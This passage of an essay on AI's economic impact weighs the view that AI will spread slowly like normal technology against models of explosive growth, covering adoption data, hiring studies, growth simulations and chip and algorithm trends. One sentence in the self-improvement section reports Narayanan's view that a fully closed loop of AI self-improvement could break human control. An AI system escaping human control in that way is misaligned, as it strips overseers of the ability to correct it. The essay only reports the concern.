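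### Where mistakes are costly

Kapoor and Narayanan expect the longest delays in safety-critical work. They had earlier examined about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour or outcomes, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods, and none used the kind of neural network behind today's language models.

One of their examples is a tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of the cases it flagged in testing were ones doctors had already spotted. The failure is a good argument for adopting such tools slowly, but hospitals adopted this one quickly, and hundreds in the US had it before outside researchers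 exposed the problem in 2021.

Regulators slow adoption. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and the European Union's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk uses. But these limits restrain only people who have to follow them. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asks whether AI really is normal. He agrees that its effects on jobs will be slow but worries about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Kapoor and Narayanan accept in their reply that an attacker can do harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption, and they rely on better defences instead. So adoption could be slow throughout the economy while a few people's misuse of AI still had drastic effects.

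### How much people use AI

More than a billion people use AI, but that number includes people who ask a chatbot for a recipe once a month. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of US adults used generative AI. Its use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, and the estimated gain in output per hour was 0.125% to 0.875%. Both ends of that range imply that people were about 25% more productive during the hours they used AI.

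AI's effect on annual growth depends on how quickly it is adopted. Suppose AI spreads to half of all working hours and makes each of them 25% more productive, so that output per hour ends up 12.5% higher. Spread over 40 years, that gain adds 0.3 percentage points a year to growth, which hardly anyone would notice. Over ten years, it adds 1.2 points a year, roughly what computers added in their best decade. Over four years, it adds 3 points a year, which would contradict the version of the view in which growth stays on trend. In every case, growth returns to normal once adoption is complete, because faster adoption only brings the same total gain sooner. A lasting acceleration would require AI's benefit per hour to keep growing.

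Business use of AI also looks smaller on closer inspection. The US Census Bureau found 9.7% of firms using AI to produce goods or services in August 2025, up from 3.7% two years earlier. That figure is more than a year old, and such surveys can miss AI built into other software. More recent spending figures show that OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning $100 billion a year by July 2026, less than 0.1% of world output. Spending understates the value of a cheap product, but it suggests that AI still does a small share of the world's work.

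Even where use is common, it is often shallow. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan's follow-up essay, reports that most US doctors told the American Medical Association they use AI. But this use includes transcribing dictated notes. Only 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

Programmers have gone furthest in adopting AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produce eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. In a 2026 conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan estimates that writing and fixing code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build, then testing, maintaining and taking responsibility for it. By Amdahl's law, if AI did that first third instantly, the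 whole job would go only about 1.5 times as fast. This fits Narayanan's report that many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, yet release software only moderately faster.

According to the keynote, unreliability is another reason for shallow use. An agent that completes 70% of tasks might succeed at the same 70% every time, so a business can hand those tasks over. Or it might fail unpredictably at any task 30% of the time, so someone has to check everything. Ordinary benchmarks give both agents the same score, so Narayanan's team measured reliability separately, including how consistent models are and whether they can detect their own failures. Over about two years of releases from three leading companies, accuracy rose sharply, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

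US productivity growth in 2025 was close to its long-run average, so no gain from AI is visible in the national figures yet. But a gain of a few tenths of a percentage point could be hidden there, since productivity growth often varies by more than that from year to year.

### Fewer people getting hired

Effects on jobs may show up sooner. Three studies published between August and November 2026 found weak employment or hiring in kinds of work AI can do, but none found mass layoffs.

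Stanford researchers Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen study how employment has changed in occupations with different levels of exposure to AI, meaning the share of their tasks that AI could do. In August 2026, in a paper whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", they found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. A year earlier, using records from the payroll company ADP, they had estimated a 13% relative decline after removing changes that affected a whole firm at once. That method rules out the possibility that exposed young people simply worked for shrinking companies. It can't rule out causes that affected junior staff in exposed occupations at many companies, such as the end of the pandemic boom in technology hiring.

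The group is also small. People of that age in the most exposed fifth of occupations hold perhaps 2% of US jobs. Even if the whole gap were lost jobs, it would be about 0.4% of employment, too little to stand out in the national unemployment rate.

In a November report covered by Axios, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that white-collar employment as a whole was 1.5 million jobs below its pre-pandemic trend, a gap equal to about 1% of all US jobs. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

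This comparison can't separate the effect of AI from that of other changes after the pandemic, including higher interest rates and companies' heavy hiring in 2021 and 2022. The decline also began only five months after the release of ChatGPT. Since AI use took up at most 3.5% of working hours more than a year later, it is unlikely to have caused the early part of the decline. The report treats AI as a possible cause, and its evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

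France is a useful comparison because its economy has had different problems. The Banque de France, the country's central bank, reported in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations than in others since late 2022. It found no discernible fall in total headcount. Comparing occupations helps rule out a general slump, which would affect all of them, but it doesn't rule out a slump that happens to be worse in office work. Firms may also have stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to do the work later. In that case AI caused the fall, but the fall is weak evidence of what AI can already do.

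Weak hiring in both countries makes some effect on young people fairly likely, but the size of the effect is unclear. Evidence from single occupations is no clearer. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in a 2025 essay that translators were among the few workers who had suffered substantial job losses, but Narayanan said in a 2026 keynote that translators' employment has been more or less stable. Employers often adjust to new technology by not replacing people who leave, so a fall in junior hiring without layoffs is compatible with both versions of the view.

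### Hanania's puzzle

In November 2026 the political commentator Richard Hanania distinguished two common predictions in the AI industry, that AI will improve very fast and that it will transform the world. He thinks events have clearly supported the first, because AI has repeatedly done things that people said it would never do. He finds the lack of disruption more puzzling as a result, and asks where the growth and job losses are and how much longer everyone has to wait.

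Hanania is right that success in predicting AI's technical progress doesn't carry over to predicting its social effects. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, described what he expected 2026 to look like. In their guide, Kapoor and Narayanan call his technical predictions eerily accurate but say that his predictions about social effects generally pointed in the wrong direction, as Kokotajlo has conceded.

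The puzzle is smaller than it looks, though, because businesses have had very little time to use the capabilities that would matter most. The time horizon of leading models doubles every three or four months, so the predecessors of a model that can do a full day's work today could do only half an hour to an hour of work a year ago. Hanania's question will be much harder to answer if, by 2030, models can do months of work and growth is still 2%.

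Slow adoption and weak links would both explain why little has happened so far. If slow adoption is the main obstacle, AI's economic gains should arrive as businesses reorganise, but if weak links are, the gains will stay small even after every business uses AI. *AI as Normal Technology* makes a good case for a delay, but a delay alone doesn't make AI's eventual effects ordinary. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that a gradual start doesn't show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies.

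### Could AI spread faster than electricity?

AI reaches people through phones, browsers and office programs they already have, so a company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of users overnight. Kapoor and Narayanan argue in their guide that this has probably made adoption only "slightly faster", because people who have access to a tool don't necessarily use it. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day.

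But this example is also evidence that adoption can speed up quickly. For months, users had to choose the reasoning models themselves. OpenAI removed that obstacle with one product update in August 2025, when GPT-5 began choosing for them. By the guide's own account, use of the reasoning models then rose dramatically.

Businesses can benefit from the same kind of shortcut. *EU best practices in AI* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CEPS, examines 18 AI systems in European industry and finds that most companies relied on outside systems, commercial platforms or specialist partners. A supplier that improves its platform can therefore improve many customers' operations at once. But all 18 systems were in operation, so they don't show how many other attempts failed.

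AI might also speed up its own adoption. OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to fit its models to their work. AI agents could take over some of that, for example by connecting old databases, writing down procedures that employees know only from experience, or training staff. If this work accounts for half of a ten-year transition, automating it instantly would cut the transition to five years. In the earlier example, AI would then add 2.4 percentage points a year to growth instead of 1.2, but for half as long.

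Adoption is harder to speed up than invention. Air traffic control still depends on mid-20th-century technology, even though its drawbacks are obvious and better technology exists. An AI system can draft a plan to replace it, but governments still have to agree on the plan, pay for it and accept the risk. In less regulated industries, new companies could avoid some of these delays by organising themselves around AI from the start and taking customers from older rivals.

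The electricity version of the view is compatible with both replies, since they imply a shorter, stronger boom instead of a slow improvement. The trend version is harder to reconcile with them, because even two extra percentage points of growth for five years would be a clear break from the past.

### Research inside the AI companies

AI companies can use AI in their own research before hospitals, courts or banks adopt their products. The same company can invent a method, turn it into a tool and reorganise its staff around it. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its software. In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted that each leading laboratory's effective workforce would grow from thousands to hundreds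 of thousands as AI systems joined it.

Kapoor and Narayanan have given this possibility more attention over time. In their 2025 essay, they considered a gradual increase in automated AI research more likely than a sudden breakthrough. In the guide that followed, they argued that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence because the main obstacles lie outside the AI system, but they admitted in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if self-improvement succeeds. In the 2026 keynote, Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" self-improvement or something similar breaks the pattern.

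He also argues there that an AI system could build its own successor without becoming humanlike, superintelligent or economically transformative. The successor might be much faster and cheaper to run without having better judgment. New medicines would still need clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years. These are good reasons to think that a laboratory advance won't immediately put everyone out of work.

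Narayanan's argument that AI remains far from human creativity has held up less well. He allowed for a few exceptions in narrow areas of mathematics, but said that language models seemed nowhere close to the "Eureka moments" of science. Within months, OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Narayanan did predict that AI would advance fastest where answers can be checked, as in mathematics, but answers can also be checked in parts of AI research. In a note on Anthropic's automation figures, he still doubts that automating tasks will lead to an intelligence explosion. He also says that a fully closed loop of self-improvement could break human control, and suggests regulating it.

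A better defense of the view is that AI research itself depends on the outside world. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that an isolated AI improving itself against benchmarks would become good at benchmarks without becoming equally good at anything else. To make progress in other fields it would need data from real use, so slow adoption would delay that progress. This seems plausible for medicine or management, where results take months or years to appear. It is less convincing for programming and chip design, the skills that matter most for building the next model, because a laboratory can test much of that work itself.

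Slow adoption does not rule out an intelligence explosion, because it could keep economic growth near 2% or 3% for years while the explosion took place inside one company. Ruling that out requires evidence that the feedback in AI research is too weak to sustain itself. For example, the futurist Ramez Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger.

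## The strongest form of the argument

The best case for the "nothing ever happens" view concedes a great deal to its critics. AI may become better than people at nearly everything, including most of research, and the new ideas that follow may speed up growth. A defender has to deny only that the last human tasks will disappear soon. The argument goes like this:

1. AI will become very capable and take over more and more tasks, in laboratories as well as in offices and factories.
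2. Automation helps to produce new ideas, which improve machines and lead to more automation.
3. Tasks are weak links, so the scarcest ones limit output however well machines do the rest.
4. For many decades, and perhaps forever, some essential tasks will need people.
5. So growth will speed up too slowly to count as a sharp break.

This version of the argument doesn't require AI to resemble earlier machines such as the loom or the tractor. Even if a machine could design its own successor, as I. J. Good imagined, the economy would still need people for jobs such as rewiring old buildings.

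The argument depends on both the premise about weak links and the premise about lasting human tasks. If a hospital could make up for a missing nurse with more software, a shortage of nurses wouldn't hold anything up, and if a machine could do the nursing, no human weak link would remain. The evidence for weak links is fairly good, because economists have long studied how businesses respond when one input gets cheaper. There is much less evidence about which tasks will stay human, because past automation can't establish which tasks machines will never do.

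*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) finds that experts' forecasts differ mainly because the experts expect different economic effects from highly capable AI, and less because they expect AI to progress at different speeds. Two economists could agree on what AI will be able to do in 2035 and still disagree about growth.

Jones supplied much of this argument but does not hold the view. He argues that faster growth requires machines to take over the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains. In his May slides, he adds that growth could explode, though slowly, and that he expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

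### From ideas to machines and back

To see how fast growth might speed up, Jones and Tonetti added a feedback loop to the model they had used to measure past automation. One turn of the loop has four steps:

1. Researchers find new ideas.
2. The ideas make machines much better at their tasks and people slightly better at theirs.
3. Machines become cheaper than people at more tasks, businesses switch, and output rises.
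4. A fixed share of output pays for research, so research spending rises and produces more ideas.

Research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so automating the economy automates research too. But ideas get harder to find as they accumulate. With the parameter values Jones and Tonetti use, permanently doubling research spending eventually raises the stock of ideas by only about 26%.

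They run the model in two ways. In one, AI continues the past, and machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they did in US business as a whole. In the other, AI breaks with the past, and all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, where the gap was 9.5 points. The March 2026 version of the paper gives these results:

| | AI continues the past | All machines improve as in the computer industry |
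|---|---|---|
| Growth in 2020, when the simulation starts | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth in 2030 | just over 2% | 6.1% |
| Growth in 2040 | just over 2% | 9.6% |
| Income in 2060 | 13% above its old trend | infinite, unless some tasks stay human |
| Growth in 2075 | 2.5% | |

On the path that continues the past, people in 2060 are about as rich as they would otherwise have been in 2066, which is consistent with both versions of the "nothing ever happens" view. On the computer path, the trend version is wrong by 2030 and the electricity version is wrong soon after.

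The dates on the computer path are best read as years since the change began. US growth has stayed near 2% in the 2020s, so the economy never started on this path at 4.2%. If tractors, kilns and cranes all began to improve like the computer industry's machines in 2030, infinite income would arrive around 2070. (Infinite income is a mathematical sign that the model has stopped describing a real economy, which would run into some other limit first.)

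Machines could improve faster than they do on the computer path, although Jones and Tonetti call the two paths extremes. Jones's slides label that path "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. But at 9.5 points a year, the lead takes more than seven years to double. Machines that improved as fast as chips did would reach the same point much sooner.

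Jones and Tonetti's projections have also changed between drafts. In January, they projected output 19% above trend by 2060 on their main path, with growth eventually reaching at least 5% a year however automation ended. The March version cut the 19% to 13%. The May slides hardly change the path that continues the past, but raise growth on the computer path to 7.3% in 2030 and 13% in 2040. Every version shows slow acceleration if AI continues the past, but the speed of the faster case is much less certain.

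### Returns above and below one

Whether growth eventually explodes in this model depends on how strongly one turn of the loop feeds the next. Suppose that total output rises by 1% and research spending rises with it. The ideas that result will eventually raise output per person by some percentage, and Jones and Tonetti call this percentage the degree of increasing returns:

*returns = 1/3 × (0.5 + 0.57 × improvement in machines from 1% more ideas)*

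The one third means that 1% more research yields only about a third of a percent more ideas. The 0.5 is the percentage by which 1% more ideas improves people at their tasks. The 0.57 is capital's share of income divided by labour's, and these shares settle at about 36% and 64% in the case the formula describes. If AI continues past trends, 1% more ideas improves machines by 4.13%, and returns are 0.95. On the computer path, it improves them by 9.96%, and returns are 2.06.

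If returns are below one, each turn of the loop adds less than the last. The gains from the self-improving compiler described earlier shrank by four fifths each turn, while those from a loop with returns of 0.95 shrink by only a twentieth. If returns are above one, each turn adds more than the last, and growth explodes even if the population stays constant. This condition is looser than the one for self-sustaining acceleration, because the model's economy also keeps building more machines and computers.

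Below one, growth settles at a steady rate:

*long-run growth = returns × population growth ÷ (1 − returns)*

Jones and Tonetti assume that population grows by 1% a year. With returns of 0.95, long-run growth is then 19% a year, so even the path that merely continues the past eventually brings growth close to the usual definition of explosive. Reaching that rate takes an extremely long time because returns are so near one. The long-run rate is also very sensitive to the exact value of returns. It would be 9% a year with returns of 0.90 and 49% with returns of 0.98. With a constant population, growth would fade to nothing for any returns below one.

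A difference this important rests on weak data. Jones and Tonetti offer a rule of thumb that connects returns to things an economist can try to measure:

*returns ≈ (0.5 + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ 3*

The automation rate is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and the 3 is the starting growth rate of total output. With an automation rate of 1.7% and an elasticity of 0.3, the rule gives 0.98, slightly more than the exact calculation. The result would cross one at an automation rate of 1.75%, and the 1.7% is ChatGPT's estimate, which is too rough to distinguish from 1.75%. The elasticity matters as much. At 0.5, the value in the January draft, the rule gives 1.3, and that draft reported returns above one. At 0.2, the rule gives about 0.88.

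Fortunately for the defenders, crossing one makes little difference for a long time. In an appendix, Jones and Tonetti treat the economy as a single quantity that grows faster as it gets bigger, which gives a rough date for the explosion:

*years until income is infinite = 1 ÷ ((returns − 1) × starting growth rate)*

On the computer path, with returns of 2.06 and growth starting at 4.2%, income would become infinite in about 23 years. It first doubles in about 12 years, and each later doubling takes slightly less than half as long as the last, as in the explosive version of Good's argument. In the full simulation this takes about 40 years, because the remaining weak links hold growth back until machines have taken over nearly all of them.

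If growth starts at 2% instead, an explosion takes 47 years with returns of 2.06 and a thousand years with returns of 1.05. An explosion within 20 years would require returns of about 3.5. The formula is rough, but it helps explain how the January draft could have returns above one and still put output only 19% above trend after 40 years. Proving that the economy has increasing returns would therefore not by itself refute the claim that nothing dramatic will happen before 2050.

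### How automation might end

The historical data can't determine what happens to the last few tasks, so Jones and Tonetti simulate three possibilities.

| What happens to human tasks | Capital's share of income | Growth in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Machines take over all of them by some date | rises to 100% | explodes |
| 3% of tasks always need people | falls to zero | falls to about 0.5% a year |
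| The human share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it | stays near 36% | 19% a year if returns are 0.95; explodes if they are 2.06 |

If machines do every task, output depends only on machines, which build more machines and keep improving. No slow task is left to limit output, at least among the tasks in the model.

If 3% of tasks stay human, machine work becomes so cheap that nearly all income goes to the people who do those tasks rather than to the machines' owners. The economy can then grow only as fast as those people get better at their work, a rate that Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year by introspection. The trend version of the view is therefore wrong in this case too, because growth ends up well below 2% in the very long run.

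In the remaining case, there is always some task that needs a person, but such tasks make up an ever smaller share of the economy. Growth can still explode in this case if the feedback loop is strong, even though people never become unnecessary. The "nothing ever happens" view therefore depends on whether some fixed share of the economy stays human.

Without a time limit, the view therefore holds only if people always do some essential tasks. The weaker claim that there will be no explosion this century is compatible with any of the three endings, provided that it takes long enough. If past trends continue, the three look the same for about 75 years, so no one could tell from growth figures which one is coming until almost 2100.

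Permanent human tasks don't guarantee a century of slow growth either. By the simple formula for weak links, automating 95% of tasks without limit would raise output 3.6-fold at an elasticity of 0.3. If that took five years, growth would average 29% a year before it slowed down. Even the more cautious estimate of a 1.7-fold rise would mean 11% a year over the same period. The argument therefore holds only if the remaining human tasks are a large part of spending or automation is slow.

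Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, show how much depends on speed. In September they published three scenarios for the US economy in 2030, without saying how likely each one is:

| Scenario | GDP in 2030, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher |
| Substantial | 8.3% higher |
| Extreme | 32% higher |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and GDP grows by 15% a year. All three scenarios have weak links, with an elasticity of 0.5, and none involves robots. Research adds well under 1% to output per worker by 2030, because it still depends on physical tasks. Korinek and colleagues call this estimate a likely lower bound, since they leave out some of the feedback between research and automation. So if AI takes over office work fast enough, growth can rise far above its trend even while weak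 links remain, robots don't improve and research barely speeds up.

Growth of 15% a year from this source couldn't last, because businesses can automate the same office work only once. But a few years of it would refute both versions of the view. The view depends mostly on its premise about how quickly human tasks disappear, and weak links support it only in combination with that premise.

### Three ways to get explosive growth

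Erdil and Besiroglu give the fullest review of the opposing arguments in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). They count growth as explosive if world output in one year is at least 30% above its previous peak, and they find three ways AI could cause such growth.

One is increasing returns. In an ordinary economy, a business that doubles its machines without hiring anyone gets less than twice the output, because each worker can use only so many machines. If AI can do the workers' jobs, investment can double the workforce as well. Doubling all the inputs should roughly double output, and the larger economy also pays for more research, so output more than doubles. Erdil and Besiroglu express the condition like this:

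*growth accelerates if returns from research + returns from inputs that investment can increase > 1*

If the returns from research are about 0.32, which already allows for ideas getting harder to find, the other inputs need returns of only 0.68 to bring the total to 1. Doubling all the machines and AI workers would then have to raise output by about 60%.

According to this theory, growth stopped accelerating in the 20th century because richer families had fewer children, so better technology no longer led to more people and more ideas. If that is right, the record of steady growth comes from an economy that couldn't invest in more workers, and it is poor evidence about one that can. Jones helped found this theory, and his simulations with Tonetti also rely on it. The two sides agree on most of the economics but disagree about how soon AI could replace people at every essential task.

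Another way is for the digital workforce to grow very fast even without any new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the cost of an AI worker in a few steps:

1. A human brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 calculations a second, or 3 × 10^22 a year.
2. In 2023, a dollar's worth of AI hardware could do about 2 × 10^18 calculations a year.
3. Hardware as powerful as a brain therefore cost about $15,000.
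4. At that price, an economy that invests a fifth of its output could grow by more than 30% a year.

For comparison, the US had about $420,000 of capital per worker. Many countries have saved a fifth of their income, so the investment isn't outlandish. The argument's doubtful assumption is that AI software will use computation as efficiently as the brain and do everything an average worker does. For physical work such as lifting a patient, a $15,000 computer would need a robot body, which would cost extra. Still, Erdil and Besiroglu's result holds even if it takes several years to put new AI workers into service.

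The last way is a burst of automation, which raises output quickly even if growth later returns to normal. The extreme scenario for 2030 is a milder example.

Erdil and Besiroglu weigh these against nine objections, including regulation, fixed inputs such as land, the difficulty of getting AI to do what people want, slow automation, and people's preference for goods and services from other people. They find several credible but none decisive, and criticize many for lacking numbers. For example, people who say that physical limits will stop explosive growth rarely work out how much growth those limits would allow.

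They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even, and they warn against placing much confidence in that figure. They also cite Tom Davidson, who in 2021 put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30%, given sufficiently advanced AI. We can't infer much about the next ten years from either estimate. But a defender who predicts no explosion this century is betting against an outcome that careful reviewers have given a 30% to about 50% chance.

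Their argument has one weakness, which is the claim that standard models predict explosive growth once AI can replace human labour in "a majority or all" tasks. When tasks are weak links, replacing people in most of them gives a large but limited gain, and only replacing them in virtually all tasks gives a lasting explosion.

### Coey and McCluskey on the simulations

The economists' model may leave out what makes AI different. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Dominic Coey complains that there is "nothing particularly 'AI' about the model", since economists could have built it from parts they had ten years ago. The model has a single stock of ideas, in which a better way to train AI systems counts the same as a better way to make paint. An AI advance can speed up further AI advances only by making the whole economy richer, which pays for more research of every kind.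 The model doesn't include the faster loop that might operate inside an AI company, so its simulations can't be evidence that this loop is weak.

Coey also questions whether ideas will stay as hard to find as they have been. AI may help scientists find and combine earlier work, or choose more promising experiments. A small change would alter the long-run result. If doubling research spending eventually raised the stock of ideas by 28% instead of 26%, returns on the path that continues past trends would rise above one. By the rough formula for timing, growth would still take a very long time to explode. For Coey's point to matter by 2050, AI would have to make research much more productive.

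He wrote in early March about the January figures. The later version's computer path partly addresses the criticism, since it allows AI to depart from historical trends. But it still treats all ideas alike and assumes that research gets a fixed share of output, however profitable it becomes.

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, accepts much of the model but disputes its inputs. He expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% on the fastest path in the May slides, and he attributes nearly all of the difference to robots. He expects general-purpose robots around 2030, and he reads Jones and Tonetti's slower path as putting them in the 2040s or later.

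McCluskey also argues that once robots can do all essential work, the elasticity of substitution between tasks stops mattering, because the weak links are no longer human. This is correct within the model, where growth explodes at any elasticity if machines do every task. The disputed value of the elasticity, 0.2 or 0.5, affects only how quickly that happens.

His case for 2030 is less convincing. He points to the rapid rise in AI time horizons and claims that the trend carries over to physical work. Time horizons are measured mostly on software tasks, where an AI system can try something thousands of times at little cost and a computer can check the result. Learning physical work is slower and more expensive because a robot's mistakes can include dropping a patient or flooding a kitchen. McCluskey replies that robot software can now learn about as well as people can and mainly needs more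 data and computing power, and that the remaining work is ordinary hardware engineering. He cites two projects that taught robots to do delicate work with their hands. They are evidence that poor dexterity need not be a permanent obstacle, but neither demonstrates a machine that can replace an electrician in any house.

Even if such a robot exists in 2030, manufacturers have to build it in large numbers and customers have to adopt it. The US labour force is about 165 million people. A factory system that built a million worker-equivalents in its first year and doubled its output every year would need more than seven years to match that number. Robots would therefore reach that scale years after McCluskey's date for the first capable one, but much sooner than the many decades that the "nothing ever happens" view requires. Even if he is wrong by ten years, the view would still be in doubt well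 before 2060.

### Land, energy, law and human company

Defenders also reply that an economy with no human weak links would still have others. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) points out that AI won't create more land or natural resources, and that organisations and politics can also limit growth. McCluskey agrees in part. He expects weak links after 2030 too, but mostly in energy.

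Land is the clearest example of a fixed input, because investment can't produce much more of it. In Erdil and Besiroglu's condition, fixed inputs could account for up to 32% of production before growth stopped accelerating, and land's share is well below that. But this assumes that the share of fixed inputs stays the same as everything else becomes abundant. If other inputs can't easily replace land, its share of spending rises as they get cheaper and could eventually pass 32%. The argument about the elasticity of substitution then applies to land as it did to labour. Nobody has good evidence on how an economy would economise on land if labour were almost free, though it might build upwards, farm indoors or move work to deserts.

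Energy is different because people can produce more of it. The sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface carries thousands of times as much energy as humanity uses. Capturing 1% of it would supply roughly fifty times today's use, enough for more than 15 years of growth at 25% a year even if energy use rose as fast as output. So energy doesn't limit output to a low level, though it could slow growth as long as power stations, solar farms and grid connections take years to build.

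Regulation could hold growth back for longer. Erdil and Besiroglu think governments could prevent explosive growth by restricting AI, but that this would generally take lasting global cooperation, because any country that held out would gain a great deal and training AI keeps getting cheaper. That is a fair point about rules on AI itself, but governments also regulate medicine, building, aviation and schools, and each can keep people in those jobs without a treaty. A country that did so would grow more slowly than one that didn't, and voters might eventually notice. They might still accept it, as they have accepted expensive housing for decades rather than allow more building near their homes.

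A preference for human service may be the most durable limit, since no invention removes it. If people always want human nurses, teachers and footballers, some tasks will never be automated. Erdil and Besiroglu think that people who raise this objection often underestimate what a truly flexible AI could offer, and they are probably right about most services. Few people care whether a human processes their insurance claim, for example. But the preference could limit growth even if it applied to only a few tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation, growth eventually falls if 3% of tasks stay human.

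McCluskey would say that such tasks don't matter, because an industrial empire can expand without kindergarten teachers or professional athletes. Factories, mines and armies could indeed grow without them, but heavy spending on human teachers and carers would slow measured GDP growth even if robots doubled the number of factories every year. A preference for human service could therefore keep GDP growth ordinary, as forecast, without preventing an intelligence explosion or a vast expansion of industry, and it would probably start to limit growth only after machines had made most other things cheap.

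## The reply from better hardware and algorithms

Critics of the view reply that AI differs from earlier automation in two ways. Its chips and algorithms improve much faster than older machinery did, and a single AI system can write code, translate a contract and summarise a medical record, so one improvement helps with many tasks. A factory owner once needed three different machines to weave cloth, add up accounts and sort letters, and a better loom didn't help with the accounts. McCluskey's argument that AI skills carry over from task to task is a version of this reply.

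### Chips

The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 chip after the release of ChatGPT, it grew roughly sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch can't yet distinguish a slowdown from a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its newest chip, Rubin, by the end of July.

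Epoch tracks sales of chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei and converts them into equivalent numbers of H100s. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the figures come from financial reports and analysts' estimates because companies often keep exact sales secret.

Epoch's nine-month doubling time isn't directly comparable to the two years that desktop computers took, because it covers all the chips that companies buy rather than a single machine. Epoch's total therefore also rises when companies buy more chips. If AI chips gave twice as much computing per dollar every two years, buyers would still have to spend 77% more each year for the total to grow 2.5-fold annually. Some of the faster growth therefore probably comes from spending, which can't outgrow the economy forever.

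### Algorithms

Algorithmic efficiency describes how little computation an AI system needs to reach a given level of performance. If a new training method gets the same test score with half the computation, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms have made it 700 times faster to train a model that matches GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. A training run that took a week in 2019 would now take about 15 minutes.

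Progress has been faster in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the least time on the same hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that they cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, in 82 steps. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a finished model has fallen even faster.

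| What stays fixed | What falls | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's skill at predicting text | training time, 2019 to 2026 | about 2.5-fold |
| The NanoGPT contest's standard | training time, 2024 to 2026 | about 5-fold |
| A chosen level of performance | cost of running a model | 9-fold to 900-fold |

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, also finds that estimates of the rate differ by about a factor of ten. One reason is that training a model and running it are separate costs. A company can make a model much cheaper to run by training a small one to imitate a large one, but it has to pay for the large one first. The estimates also depend on which model is being improved. Volunteers in a speedrun can tune everything to one small model, and their tricks may not help with any other. AI companies also keep their best methods secret, and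 Cunningham and colleagues list the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside these companies among the biggest unknowns.

Gains in algorithmic efficiency also depend heavily on the size of the training run. An earlier estimate put the gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. When Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations in small training runs in 2025, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its advantage over older designs grows with the size of the run.

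Suppose a new design is no better than the old one in a small run, but its advantage doubles every time the run gets ten times bigger. In a run a million times bigger, it needs 1/64 as much computation as the old one. A researcher who tested only small models would see no progress. Multiplying the growth in chips by the growth in algorithmic efficiency gives a gain of about sixfold a year. But if many algorithmic gains appear only in very large runs, the two trends are not independent, and a shortage of chips would slow both.

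### How METR measures time horizons

Better chips and algorithms matter only if they let models do more. The most widely used measure of that is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
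2. It pays skilled professionals to do most of them and averages the times of those who succeed.
3. An AI model attempts each task six times.
4. METR fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer for people. The time horizon is the length at which this chance is 50%.

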